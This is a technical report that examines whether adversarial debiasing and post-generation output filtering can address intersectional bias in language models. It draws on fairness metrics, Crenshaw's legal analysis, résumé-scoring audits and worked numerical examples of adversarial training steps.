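# Why adversarial training and output filtering struggle with intersectional bias in language models

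## What the two methods are and what is claimed against them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and it reproduces the stereotypes in that writing along with the grammar and the facts. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, uses "social bias" to mean unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that grow out of historical differences in power. Most early work looked at one characteristic at a time, such as sex or race. Intersectional bias is bias against people with a particular combination of characteristics. For example, a model may treat Black women worse than one would expect from how it treats women and how it treats Black people.

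Two common methods for reducing bias in language models are adversarial debiasing, which acts during training, and post-generation correction (or output filtering), which acts on the generated text. Critics argue that both work poorly against intersectional bias. Evaluating this criticism requires a rough understanding of how language models work internally and how researchers measure unfairness.

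### From text to vectors and back

A language model produces text one small piece at a time:

1. The program splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention mixes into a token's vector some information from the tokens before it, so the vector for "doctor" after "my mother is a" differs from the one after "my father is a".
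3. From the vector at the last position, the model computes a score $s_i$ for every token in its vocabulary.
4. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$.
5. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

The vectors inside the model are its representations of the text. Bias can show in the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, before it has written any. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compares the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men". If the model's scores are 2 for "women" and 1 for "men", the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, leaving all other tokens aside, which is a gap of 0.46. By the paper's definition,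 a fair model would have a gap near zero.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that control these calculations. A loss function measures how badly the model predicted each next token in the training text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. If engineers add a second term to the loss, the same procedure also pushes the model towards a second goal.

A good deal of debiasing research concerns another use of language models, in which an engineer trains a classifier on the model's representation of a text, for instance to sort CVs, instead of letting the model write. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes the whole system as $f(x) = c(h(x))$, where an encoder $h$ turns the text $x$ into a vector $h(x)$ and a classifier $c$ turns that vector into a decision. If $h(x)$ holds no information about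 a person's race, the decision cannot depend on race, which is the basic reason for removing such information from representations.

An engineer who wants less bias can step in at four places:

- the data, for example by adding a copy of each training sentence with "he" and "she" swapped
- the training, by changing the loss
- the internal vectors, by deleting or shifting parts of them once training is over
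- the finished text

(One can also intervene between the last two, at the moment when the program picks a token, and make offensive words less probable. Gallegos and colleagues class this with other changes to how a trained model runs, separately from the rewriting of finished text.)

Adversarial debiasing takes place during training. Engineers train the model for its task alongside a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict an attribute such as sex or race from the model's representation or output, and they reward the model when the adversary fails. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) sets out a general version for text and census data, with gender or zip code as the attribute to hide. The term "adversarial training" often means training a model to withstand hostile inputs, but this report does not use it in that sense.

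Post-generation correction detects, blocks or rewrites a model's output without changing the model. The simplest form, lexical correction, replaces listed words and phrases with neutral ones, for example "chairman" with "chair".

The two methods therefore tend to be used in different settings. When a model serves only as an encoder for a classifier, it generates no text for output filtering to correct. Adversarial debiasing can work in that setting, which is where Elazar and Goldberg tested it.

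### Two kinds of harm and three measures

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, that should not sway a decision or a description. A data set that records sex with two values and race with five has two protected attributes and up to ten intersectional groups. Deleting the columns for sex and race is not enough to prevent bias, because other features can stand in for them. This is especially difficult with text because, as Elazar and Goldberg point out, the way people write can reveal their age, race and gender even when they mention none of these.

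Gallegos and colleagues sort the resulting harms into two families. Harm by description, usually called "representational harm", covers stereotypes, insults, and language that leaves people out or misrepresents them. The usual term has no special connection with vector representations. One of their examples is a chatbot that answers "I'm an autistic dad" with "I'm sorry to hear that". A model that makes the surgeon a man in 90 out of 100 stories would also fit. Harm by allocation concerns who gets what. For example, a screening model might invite 40 of 100 male applicants to interview but only 24 of 100 equally qualified female applicants.

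Arzaghi and colleagues similarly distinguish bias in the model itself, however it is used, from bias in the decisions people make with it. They link the first mainly to stereotypes and the second to unequal treatment. The first can also lead to the second. A stereotype about who repays loans can affect who gets one, and Gallegos and colleagues likewise warn that harms of description can contribute to harms of allocation.

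Researchers have settled on a few measures for decisions. In the earlier example of the screening model, suppose that 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women are qualified.

- Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The rates here are 0.40 and 0.24, so the model misses parity by 0.16.
- The disparate impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher: 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6.
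- The true positive rate gap concerns only those who merit a positive decision. If the model invites 35 of the 50 qualified men and 20 of the 50 qualified women, the rates are 0.70 and 0.40 and the gap is 0.30.

A disparate impact ratio below 0.8 was long a warning sign under US federal hiring guidelines. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has approved a final rule rescinding those guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), so the 0.8 in many papers is best read as a convention.

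The true positive rate gap has a formal version that recurs in the debiasing literature. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, write $Z$ for the protected attribute, $Y$ for the correct answer and $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, and define

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{z,y} = P[\hat{Y} = y \mid Z = z, Y = y], \qquad \mathrm{GAP}_{z,y} = \mathrm{TPR}_{z,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{z',y}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the two groups. If the model has to choose among many answers, say 28 professions, there is one gap per answer. Ravfogel and colleagues combine them by taking the root mean square, so that a gap in favour of men in one profession cannot cancel a gap in favour of women in another. Gaps of 0.3 and −0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.1 but a root mean square of about 0.22.

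These measures can disagree. Suppose 60 of the men and 30 of the women were qualified and the model invited exactly those 90 people. The true positive rate gap would be zero, but the demographic parity gap would be 0.30. So the claim that a method reduces bias is hard to interpret without knowing which measure went down.

Bias is harder to measure in generated text, which has no yes-or-no outcomes to count. The common workaround is to score the text for sentiment or gendered words and compare the scores across groups. Gallegos and colleagues distinguish local bias, which appears in the choice of a particular word (what comes after "The woman was known for" as against "The man was known for"), from global bias, which appears across a whole passage, such as a generally colder tone. A word list has a decent chance of catching local bias, but it is much less clear what it could do about tone.

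### The claim and its premises

Ranjan, Grover and Polyzou (2026) briefly make the case against both methods in *POSITION*, a position paper from March. They present the weaknesses of existing methods as the reason for their own remedy, which combines a mathematical remapping of the model's internal vectors with retrieved external documents. They report no experiments on the existing methods, so their claim depends on the works they cite.

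They write that the effectiveness of model-level interventions such as adversarial training "diminishes when confronted with multifaceted or intersectional biases". They say this is because these methods work on categories fixed in advance, such as gender or race, and adapt poorly to anything else. They also complain that retraining a large model is expensive and can make it less fluent. Those complaints may be fair, but they apply equally to a single attribute, so they don't explain why combinations would be especially difficult.

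They argue that post-generation correction makes "superficial lexical substitutions", which often disturb the meaning of the text and leave the causes of the bias in place. A filter might catch "aggressive negotiator", but it would miss stories that always give the leading part to the same kind of person. Ranjan and colleagues extend the criticism to methods that adjust word probabilities during generation.

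Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Combinations of attributes produce bias that does not show on any single attribute.
2. An adversary penalises only what it can predict.
3. Correction works on wording.
4. The bias arises in the model's representations and reasoning.

The case against adversarial debiasing is that if one adversary is given labels for sex and another labels for race, both may miss a pattern that marks out Black women in particular, so the model isn't penalized for keeping it. Such patterns are at least possible in principle. Gallegos and colleagues note that a model can satisfy a group fairness measure for each group and still violate it for people who belong to several. But what an adversary can predict depends partly on the labels its designers supply, and they could supply a combined label for race and sex. Whether that works in practice is an empirical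 question, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

The argument against correction relies on the claims about wording and about where bias arises. Editing finished text leaves the model's vectors unchanged almost by definition, and Arzaghi and colleagues make the same point about output-level methods in general. This alone doesn't show that correction fails, because the vectors do readers no harm if the correction catches everything and readers see only the corrected text. The origin of the bias matters when the filter misses something, or when the same model also encodes text for a classifier whose decisions don't pass through a text filter. The claim about wording is weaker for systems that rewrite whole sentences, since they can do more than swap listed words.

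Ranjan and colleagues cite two papers for the intersectional part of the claim, *Null It Out* and one by Elazar and Goldberg. Both tested protected attributes one at a time, so they support that part less strongly than its wording suggests.

Elazar and Goldberg trained classifiers on tweets and tried to hide race, gender or age from them, each as a two-way split. Their race labels came from one Twitter corpus and their gender and age labels from another, so they had no tweets labelled for both race and gender and could not have tested for Black women even had they wished to. Gender and age did come from the same corpus, but they hid one or the other. Their finding, that a fresh classifier can often recover an attribute after the adversary has failed to, concerns single attributes. (In an appendix, Ranjan and colleagues cite the same work as an example of adversarial methods succeeding. Both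 readings have something to them, but neither has to do with combinations.)

Ravfogel and colleagues used nullspace projection instead of an adversary. This method repeatedly deletes from a representation the directions that a linear classifier uses to predict an attribute. They applied it to gender in word vectors, race in tweets and gender in short biographies. Their definitions allow an attribute with any number of values, so a combined label would fit, but they did not try one. Neither team tested a model that writes text, so their results are even less direct evidence about large language models.

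Given these results, it is reasonable to guess that if an adversary leaves traces of race when race is all it has to remove, it will probably leave traces of race and sex together. But the position paper's claim is stronger, because "diminishes" is a comparison. Establishing it would require debiasing a model and showing that the method does less for intersectional groups than for single attributes, and neither of the cited works measures how much the method does for intersectional groups.

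## How intersectional bias differs from bias on each attribute

The idea that discrimination can fall on a combination of attributes comes from US employment law. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw developed it in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) from three lawsuits that Black women had brought against their employers. The case against General Motors is the most useful here because the company had shut out Black women almost completely, and a test for sex discrimination still did not detect this.

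### The General Motors case

Until May 1970, General Motors kept women off most of the assembly line at its St. Louis plant. It employed women in the "cushion room", where workers made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. The only Black woman at the plant before 1970 was a janitor, according to the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). The plant then hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it cut its workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, under a "last hired, first fired" rule. All of the plant's roughly 155 Black women except the janitor lost their jobs.

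In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), five Black women sued General Motors on behalf of Black women as a class. The U.S. District Court, E.D. Missouri, ruled against them, holding that they could sue over race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both".

The sex claim failed partly because the company had employed women, all of them white, as Crenshaw points out, before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. The court therefore concluded that the seniority rule couldn't be carrying forward any past discrimination against women.

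The court dismissed the race claim without ruling on its merits, which left the women free to bring it again. It had wanted to merge the claim with another race case against General Motors, and dismissed it only after the judge in that case refused. The women had objected to the merger all along because their claim was not purely about race.

(The appeal judges did not fully accept this reasoning, although they upheld part of the ruling on other grounds. Crenshaw notes that other courts did accept that the law protects Black women.)

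Crenshaw distinguishes four ways a Black woman may experience discrimination. She may face the same discrimination as white women, the same as Black men, or both at once, which Crenshaw calls "double-discrimination". Or she may face discrimination as a Black woman, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Single-attribute tests are liable to miss this last kind.

Crenshaw also observes that white men who sue for "reverse discrimination" combine race and sex too, and she found no court that had rejected their claims for that reason. Everyone belongs to some intersectional group, so intersectional bias may not always fall on the people one would expect.

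### Counting the groups

The trial judge feared a flood of new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The worry has some basis. Suppose that a data set records $k$ attributes with two values each. There are three ways to divide people up:

- **Independent groups** fix one attribute and ignore the rest, as in "women" or "Black people". There are $2k$ of them.
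- **Intersectional groups** fix every attribute, as in "Black women" when the attributes are race and sex. There are $2^k$.
- **Overlapping subgroups** fix any selection of attributes and leave the others open. Each attribute can take its first value, take its second value or stay open, which gives $3^k$.

With two attributes the overlapping subgroups are the four independent groups, the four intersectional groups and the whole population, which makes nine. The numbers soon diverge:

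| Attributes | Independent groups | Intersectional groups | Overlapping subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,049 |

The same counting applies to attributes with more than two values. The earlier example, with two values for sex and five for race, has 7 independent groups, 10 intersectional groups and 3 × 6 = 18 overlapping subgroups.

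Overlapping subgroups matter because bias may affect people with a combination of some, but not all, of the recorded attributes. If a data set records race, sex and disability, a model might treat disabled women badly whatever their race. A test on sex alone would dilute the effect by including women who aren't disabled. A test on only the finest groups would split the evidence by race, leaving less for each group of disabled women.

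### How equal averages can hide an unequal group

Here is a made-up example in which 620 people apply for something and half of them get it.

| | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 192 of 400 (48%) | 58 of 100 (58%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Women | 58 of 100 (58%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Both | 250 of 500 (50%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | 310 of 620 (50%) |

Men and women succeed equally often, and so do white and Black applicants, so the demographic parity gap is zero and the disparate impact ratio is 1 on each attribute. These decisions would not help an adversary predict sex alone or race alone. But 10% of Black women succeed, about a sixth of the rate for Black men or white women.

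At a 50% rate, 10 of the 20 Black women would have succeeded, so they are 8 short. Women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole are both at exactly 50%, so white women and Black men must each be 8 over, and white men must be 8 short. In any two-by-two table where the overall rates are equal on each attribute, the four groups differ from the average by the same number of people. Those 8 people are 2 percentage points for 400 white men, which is hard to notice, but 40 points for 20 Black women. The smaller the group, the more severe the bias that equal averages can hide.

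Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in a 2018 paper that also offers an algorithm for finding the affected groups. The name alludes to politicians who draw voting districts to get the result they want, but in a model the problem can arise without anyone intending it. If engineers train a model to equalise outcomes by sex and by race, and check nothing else, the model can pass both checks with the outcomes in the table above.

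### Added disadvantages and interactions

A group can be the worst off without any fairness gerrymandering. Suppose a model approves 60% of white men, 50% of Black men, 45% of white women and 35% of Black women. The approval rate is 10 points lower for Black people than for white people of the same sex, and 15 points lower for women than for men of the same race. Black women are 25 points behind white men, which is the sum of the two gaps. This additive disadvantage corresponds roughly to Crenshaw's double discrimination.

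An interaction is whatever remains after one adds up the separate effects. If $p$ is a group's rate of favourable decisions, and the subscripts stand for Black and white women and men, the interaction is

$$I = p_{BW} - p_{WW} - p_{BM} + p_{WM}$$

In the additive case, this comes to 35 − 45 − 50 + 60 = 0. It comes to 10 − 58 − 58 + 48 = −58 points in the 620-applicant table, where being Black raises a man's chances by 10 points and lowers a woman's by 48.

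If the disadvantage is purely additive, a debiasing method that fully closes the sex gap and the race gap also closes the gap for Black women, without addressing the intersection separately. A gap can remain after both are closed only if sex and race interact. Evidence that Black women fare worst therefore does not, on its own, show that single-attribute methods will fail them.

The size of an interaction depends on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. In the additive example, being Black multiplies a man's chances by 50/60, and being a woman multiplies a white person's by 45/60. Multiplying the two effects predicts 37.5% for Black women, so their actual 35% looks like a small interaction. A weak interaction can therefore appear or vanish with the choice of scale, but one in which race helps men and hurts women appears on both.

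A stereotype can also attach to a combination of attributes but to neither attribute alone. Crenshaw criticises feminist writing that says society sees men as powerful and women as passive, because society sees neither Black men as powerful nor Black women as passive. Guo and Caliskan (2021) call such associations emergent intersectional biases and look for them in the vectors that language models assign to words. Weakening a model's link between "women" and "passive" would not change what else the model associates with Black women in particular.

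### Résumé studies

Hiring experiments show interactions in language models most clearly, because researchers can keep a résumé the same and vary only the name. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions and gave each résumé a name that suggests a sex and a race. They had GPT-3.5 score each résumé from 0 to 100.

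On average, women scored 0.452 points above men and Black candidates scored 0.074 points below white ones. Judged by these two numbers, the model favours women and is close to neutral on race. The four groups look different. Compared with white men:

- Black women scored 0.379 points higher
- white women scored 0.223 points higher
- Black men scored 0.303 points lower

The small race gap is an average of two larger gaps in opposite directions. Black men scored 0.303 below white men, while Black women scored 0.156 above white women. If the effects of race and gender were additive, Black women would have scored about 0.08 below white men (0.223 − 0.303), so the interaction is about 0.46 points in their favour, as large as the gap between men and women.

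These numbers also show what a correction on each attribute could and couldn't do. Imagine an engineer who subtracts 0.452 points from every woman's score and adds 0.074 to every Black candidate's, which cancels both average gaps. Black women would then tie with white men, while Black men and white women would both sit 0.229 points below them. The correction shrinks the differences, since the widest gap had been 0.68 points, but it leaves a pattern that no test on sex or race alone would detect. (This is arithmetic on the published scores. An and colleagues did not try any such correction.)

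The effects are small in practice. If an employer hired everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of candidates would be hired. Compared with otherwise similar white men, Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher, white women's 1.4 points higher and Black men's 1.4 points lower. These differences would comfortably pass the conventional 0.8 threshold for the disparate impact ratio. But the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. An and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 random subsamples, each a fifth of the data, and the advantage for Black women exceeded 0.2 points in more than 99% of them. The pattern also held when they added real job advertisements to the prompt, with or without an equal-opportunity statement.

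The team later extended the work to five leading models. Its summary, VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, reports broadly the same pattern, in which the models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men despite identical qualifications.

Other audits agree only in part. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women over men and non-white candidates over white ones. They suspect, but are not sure, that this comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to correct bias. If they are right, some of the bias in current hiring tests may be a side effect of earlier debiasing. Neither study tests whether such corrections affect Black women more than Black men.

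*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares résumés for six race-gender groups with résumés that carry no name. The effects differed by model, type of résumé and group, and no single ranking of the groups held throughout. One model, labelled "Gemini-slow", penalised only Black men in a human-resources setting, which suggests an interaction between race and gender. The paper treats this result as exploratory because it was significant only before correction for the number of comparisons.

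The paper reports that effect as a Cohen's $d$ of 1.3, which is also easy to misread. This is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Language models often give nearly the same score every time, which makes the spread tiny, so even a small difference can produce a large $d$. If a model scores one group at about 85 and another at about 84, with a spread of half a point, $d$ is 2 even though the groups are one point apart on a 100-point scale. *Fairness Is Not Enough* itself warns about this.

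In earlier work that tested language models as search engines, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found race-gender disparities when the models retrieved résumés to match a job. The later studies are closer to how employers would use a chatbot, and they make it harder to predict which group a model will disfavour. Black men fare worst in several of these results. A debiasing method that assumed Black women were the most disadvantaged would have targeted the wrong group in An and colleagues' data.

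### Bias that single-attribute tests miss

Résumé audits cover one kind of decision. Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025), in *HINTER*, built a tool that searches for intersectional bias across many tasks. It works as follows:

1. It takes an existing text, such as a film review, and records the label that a model gives it.
2. It looks for words connected with two attributes out of race, gender and body, using word pairs from a large collection of annotated social media posts.
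3. It makes three altered copies. One changes the word for the first attribute, one changes the word for the second, and one changes both.
4. It discards copies whose grammatical structure no longer matches the original. This removes about 98% of them.
5. It runs the model on the remaining copies. If the double change alters the label, the tool counts an intersectional bias. If neither single change alters the label but the double change does, it counts a hidden one.

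GPT-3.5's verdict on one review stayed negative when only "British" was changed to "Pakistani" or only "people" to "trans women", but it became positive when both changes were made.

Souani and colleagues used the tool to test 18 models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and several versions of BERT, an older type of model that encodes text. The inputs came from film reviews and four collections of legal documents. Of the inputs with a double change, 14.61% altered the model's label, and 16.62% of those cases were hidden. So about 2.4% of all double changes altered the label when the matching single changes did not.

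These figures support the premise that single-attribute tests are incomplete, but the tool counts any change of label as bias, whatever its direction and whether or not it harms anyone. The film review above became positive, for example, and it is hard to say whom that harms. The rate also depends heavily on the task. When GPT-3.5 had to choose several labels out of 100 for European Union laws, 91% of the double changes altered its answer, probably more because the task is unstable than because the model is prejudiced. On film reviews, with only two possible labels, 7.12% of the double changes altered the answer, and 28% of those cases were hidden.

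Hidden cases do not prove an interaction in the strict sense either. Suppose a model computes a score for a review and classifies it as positive if the score is above zero. The original scores −0.5, and each change of wording adds 0.3. Either change alone gives −0.2, which is still negative, but both together give +0.1, which is positive. The tool would record a hidden intersectional bias even though the two effects only add up. The distinction may not matter to someone harmed by the decision, but it matters for debiasing, because a method that removed each effect separately would remove this bias too.

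Souani and colleagues also report that single-attribute testing misses five times as many cases as intersectional testing, 57,160 against 11,705. This is mostly because the tool produced nearly five times as many biased double changes as biased single ones. About 17% of each kind had no biased counterpart of the other kind. Testing only combinations would therefore miss cases too, and a thorough audit would need both.

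### Questions about two people

More recently, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark for stereotypes. One question describes a Black man and a white woman who each walk up to the narrator, and asks who was trying to buy drugs. In the ambiguous version, the text gives no evidence either way, so the correct answer is that one can't tell. In the clear version, the text adds that the man was lost and the woman was looking to buy pot. The team used 5,232 questions that combine race with gender and 2,880 that combine race with social class, which is indicated by people's jobs.

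On the ambiguous questions about race and gender, five of the six models correctly declined to choose at least 99% of the time. The sixth, a small version of Llama 3, did so only 24% of the time. The same five models did worse on the questions about race and class, correctly declining 82% to 91% of the time.

The clear questions about race and class gave the models the facts they needed to answer. All six models still did better when the true answer fitted a stereotype than when it went against one. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got 80% of the first kind right and 67% of the second, and GPT-4o got 79% and 67%.

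For race and gender, the paper reports the reverse in five of the six models, with higher accuracy on answers that go against stereotypes. This result is somewhat suspect because each model's published accuracy on those questions is identical to its bias score to two decimal places: 0.98 for GPT-4o, 0.57 for Llama 3, and likewise for the other four. The two numbers come from different formulas, so a copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

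A more basic problem with using this study as evidence of interactions is that the team kept only questions in which the two people differ on both attributes, such as a white dentist and a Latino taxi driver. If a model wrongly suspects the taxi driver, the cause could be his ethnicity, his job or the combination. The team removed the questions in which the two people differ on a single attribute, which would have helped to separate these causes. According to Boufaied and colleagues, the original BBQ study by Parrish and colleagues found no clear overall pattern for race and gender and only a small effect for race and class. BBQ therefore gives decent evidence that models rely on stereotypes about people with several attributes, but rather weak evidence that the combination has an effect of its own.

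The study does demonstrate how much depends on the choice of measure. It uses two measures of fairness across intersectional groups, and the 620-applicant table helps to explain why they disagree. The first, a version of statistical parity, takes each group's distance from the overall rate and multiplies it by the group's share of the population:

$$\mathrm{SF} = \max_s \, |P - P_s| \cdot w_s$$

Here $P$ is the overall rate of favourable outcomes, $P_s$ is the rate for group $s$ and $w_s$ is that group's share. For Black women in the table, this gives 0.40 × 20/620, or about 0.013, which is very close to a perfectly fair model's score of zero. White men get the same value, since both groups have 8 fewer favourable outcomes than they would at the overall rate.

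The second measure, differential fairness, compares rates between groups regardless of group size. It is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which the probability of any outcome differs between any two groups by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The largest ratio in the table is 0.58/0.10 = 5.8, so $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 5.8$, or about 1.76.

In the BBQ study, the first measure never rose above 0.03, so anyone who looked only at that measure would have concluded that the models were fair. But on the clear questions about race and class, the second measure ranged from 0.36 to 1.11. A value of 1.11 means that one group got the favourable outcome (or the unfavourable one) about three times as often as another. A weakness of the second measure is that it becomes infinite when one group has no favourable outcomes, which happened with five of the six models on the clear questions about race and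 gender.

Unlike these tests, *Language models generate widespread intersectional biases* examines text that models write freely, using 500,000 outputs from five models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier. It reports that the models were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to leave out or subordinate characters with minoritised identities, even though the prompts did not mention identity. This headline figure pools race, gender and sexual orientation, alone or in combination, so it cannot separate the effect of a combination from the effects of its parts.

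### The objection that small groups are noisy

The usual objection to measuring intersectional bias, that the groups are too small for reliable estimates, has some merit. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from 500 people is typically off by about 2 percentage points, while an estimate from 20 people is typically off by about 11. An audit with 20 Black women would therefore be unlikely to distinguish a true rate of 40% from one of 50%.

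Large differences can still be detected. If Black women in the 620-applicant table each had a 50% chance of success, the probability that 2 or fewer out of 20 would succeed is about 1 in 5,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, provided the auditor chose to examine Black women before seeing the results.

The problem gets worse when the auditor searches through many groups. With ten two-valued attributes, there are 1,024 intersectional groups. If each had 20 members and a true success rate of 50%, almost one audit in five would find at least one group with 2 or fewer successes by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor who tested all 1,024 groups could expect around 50 false alarms. Correcting for this requires stronger evidence for each group, which is hardest to get for small groups.

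But a group can be faring badly even when the evidence is not significant. Crenshaw gives an example from *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another of the three lawsuits. The court did not let a Black woman represent all women or use the company's overall figures on women, so she had only the statistics on Black women. Few Black women held senior jobs there, but the court found these statistics inadequate, partly because promoting just two more Black women to supervisor would have brought them up to the expected number.

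The objection has less force for language models than for employers or banks, because researchers can create as many test cases as they can afford. An and colleagues could create thousands of Black male applicants instead of waiting for them to apply for a job. Differences of a third of a point on a 100-point scale were highly significant in their experiment, but would be invisible in most companies' records. Small samples in this field are often a choice. For example, in *Invisible Influences*, Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues (2026) examined six combinations of identities and settings with only 20 prompts each, and describe their material as a proof of concept.

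Synthetic tests have their own limits. A name is an imperfect signal of race and may also suggest class or age, and a fictitious résumé is tidier than a real one. Synthetic tests also help more with auditing than with training on real records. When an engineer trains a classifier on a company's past decisions, a debiasing method can learn only from the Black women in that data, who are the same 20 people.

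## How adversarial debiasing works

Adversarial debiasing trains a model on records such as past hiring decisions. Each record must include a text (or a list of features), a correct answer and a label for the protected attribute.

The other kind of adversarial training, against hostile inputs, doesn't require such a label. Engineers change the inputs, which adversarial debiasing leaves alone, and train the model to give the right answer anyway. For example, they may misspell an insult so that a filter might miss it.

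The debiasing method grew out of work on images. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as synthetic images, to work on another. They trained a network whose representation would not reveal which kind of image it had received. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) applied the idea to fairness by hiding a person's sex or race instead.

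### Two opposed losses

The method adds a third part to the encoder $h$ and task classifier $c$ introduced earlier. This is the adversary $a$, which predicts the protected attribute $z$ from the same vector $h(x)$ that the classifier uses to predict the correct answer $y$. Training looks for a solution to

$$\min_{h,\,c}\;\max_{a}\;\; L_{\text{task}}\big(c(h(x)),\,y\big) \;-\; \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}\big(a(h(x)),\,z\big)$$

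Training updates the adversary's weights to lower its loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$, and the encoder's weights to lower the task loss and raise $L_{\text{adv}}$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much raising $L_{\text{adv}}$ counts in the encoder's updates. Without the task loss, as Edwards and Storkey point out, an encoder could defeat every adversary by giving all texts the same vector.

Standard training software lowers a loss by computing its gradient, which is a list of how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It works backwards from the loss through the network. The difficulty is that the encoder and the adversary need to move $L_{\text{adv}}$ in opposite directions. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the two. On the way forward, the layer passes the vector on unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$. With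 a learning rate $\mu$, which sets the size of each step, the weights $\theta$ of the three parts change as follows:

$$\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_h} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_h}\right), \qquad \theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c - \mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_c}, \qquad \theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_a}$$

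### One training step in numbers

Suppose a qualified woman's CV says that she managed a team and was captain of the women's chess club. A toy model could process it like this:

1. The encoder multiplies each of the two features by a weight of 1, which gives the vector (1, 1).
2. The task classifier has weights 1 and 0.5, so its score is 1.5. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns this into a probability of 0.82 that she is qualified.
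3. The adversary has weights 0 and 2, so its score is 2, and it gives a probability of 0.88 that the applicant is a woman.
4. The gradient of the task loss with respect to the encoder's two weights is (−0.182, −0.091), so raising either weight would improve the task prediction. The gradient of the adversary's loss is (0, −0.238), so raising the chess weight would also help the adversary.
5. With $\lambda = 1$, the encoder's combined gradient is (−0.182, −0.091 + 0.238), or (−0.182, 0.147). With a learning rate of 1 (far larger than in practice), the management weight rises to 1.18 and the chess weight falls to 0.85.

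The task classifier and the adversary update their own weights in the same step. Afterwards, the classifier's probability that she is qualified is 0.88, and the adversary's probability that she is a woman has fallen only from 0.881 to 0.875. It would have fallen to 0.85 if the adversary had not updated its weights. Real training repeats such steps over batches of many texts.

The example also shows a drawback of adversarial debiasing. Being captain of a club is some evidence of leadership, but the encoder now gives it less weight because it also reveals her sex.

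The choice of $\lambda$ matters a lot, and no setting seems to work everywhere. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the task loss would dominate and the chess weight would rise to 1.04. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) varied $\lambda$ when training a model to judge whether tweets were happy or sad, with race as the protected attribute. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to about 1 narrowed the true positive rate gap and improved accuracy, but above roughly 16 the model became more biased again. Accuracy improved partly because race was correlated with sentiment in the training tweets but not in the test tweets, so a model that relied on race did badly on the test. On a similar task, Elazar and Goldberg found that a $\lambda$ of 5 left the sentiment classifier at chance.

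### Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's update rule

With a small $\lambda$, a step that improves the task prediction can help the adversary too, as in the example above. Zhang and colleagues add a term to prevent this. Their model, which they call the predictor, has weights $W$ and task loss $L_P$, and the adversary has loss $L_A$. They move the predictor's weights against

$$\nabla_W L_P \;-\; \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P \;-\; \alpha\, \nabla_W L_A$$

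Here $\nabla_W$ is the gradient with respect to $W$, and $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$. The middle term is the projection of the task gradient onto the adversary's gradient, which is the part of the task gradient that also affects the adversary. Subtracting it leaves only the part that does not affect the adversary, at least for a small step.

In the CV example, the projection is (0, −0.091), and removing it from the task gradient leaves (−0.182, 0). With $\alpha = 0.2$, the last term adds 0.048 to the second component. The chess weight falls to 0.95, whereas plain gradient reversal with the same setting would have raised it.

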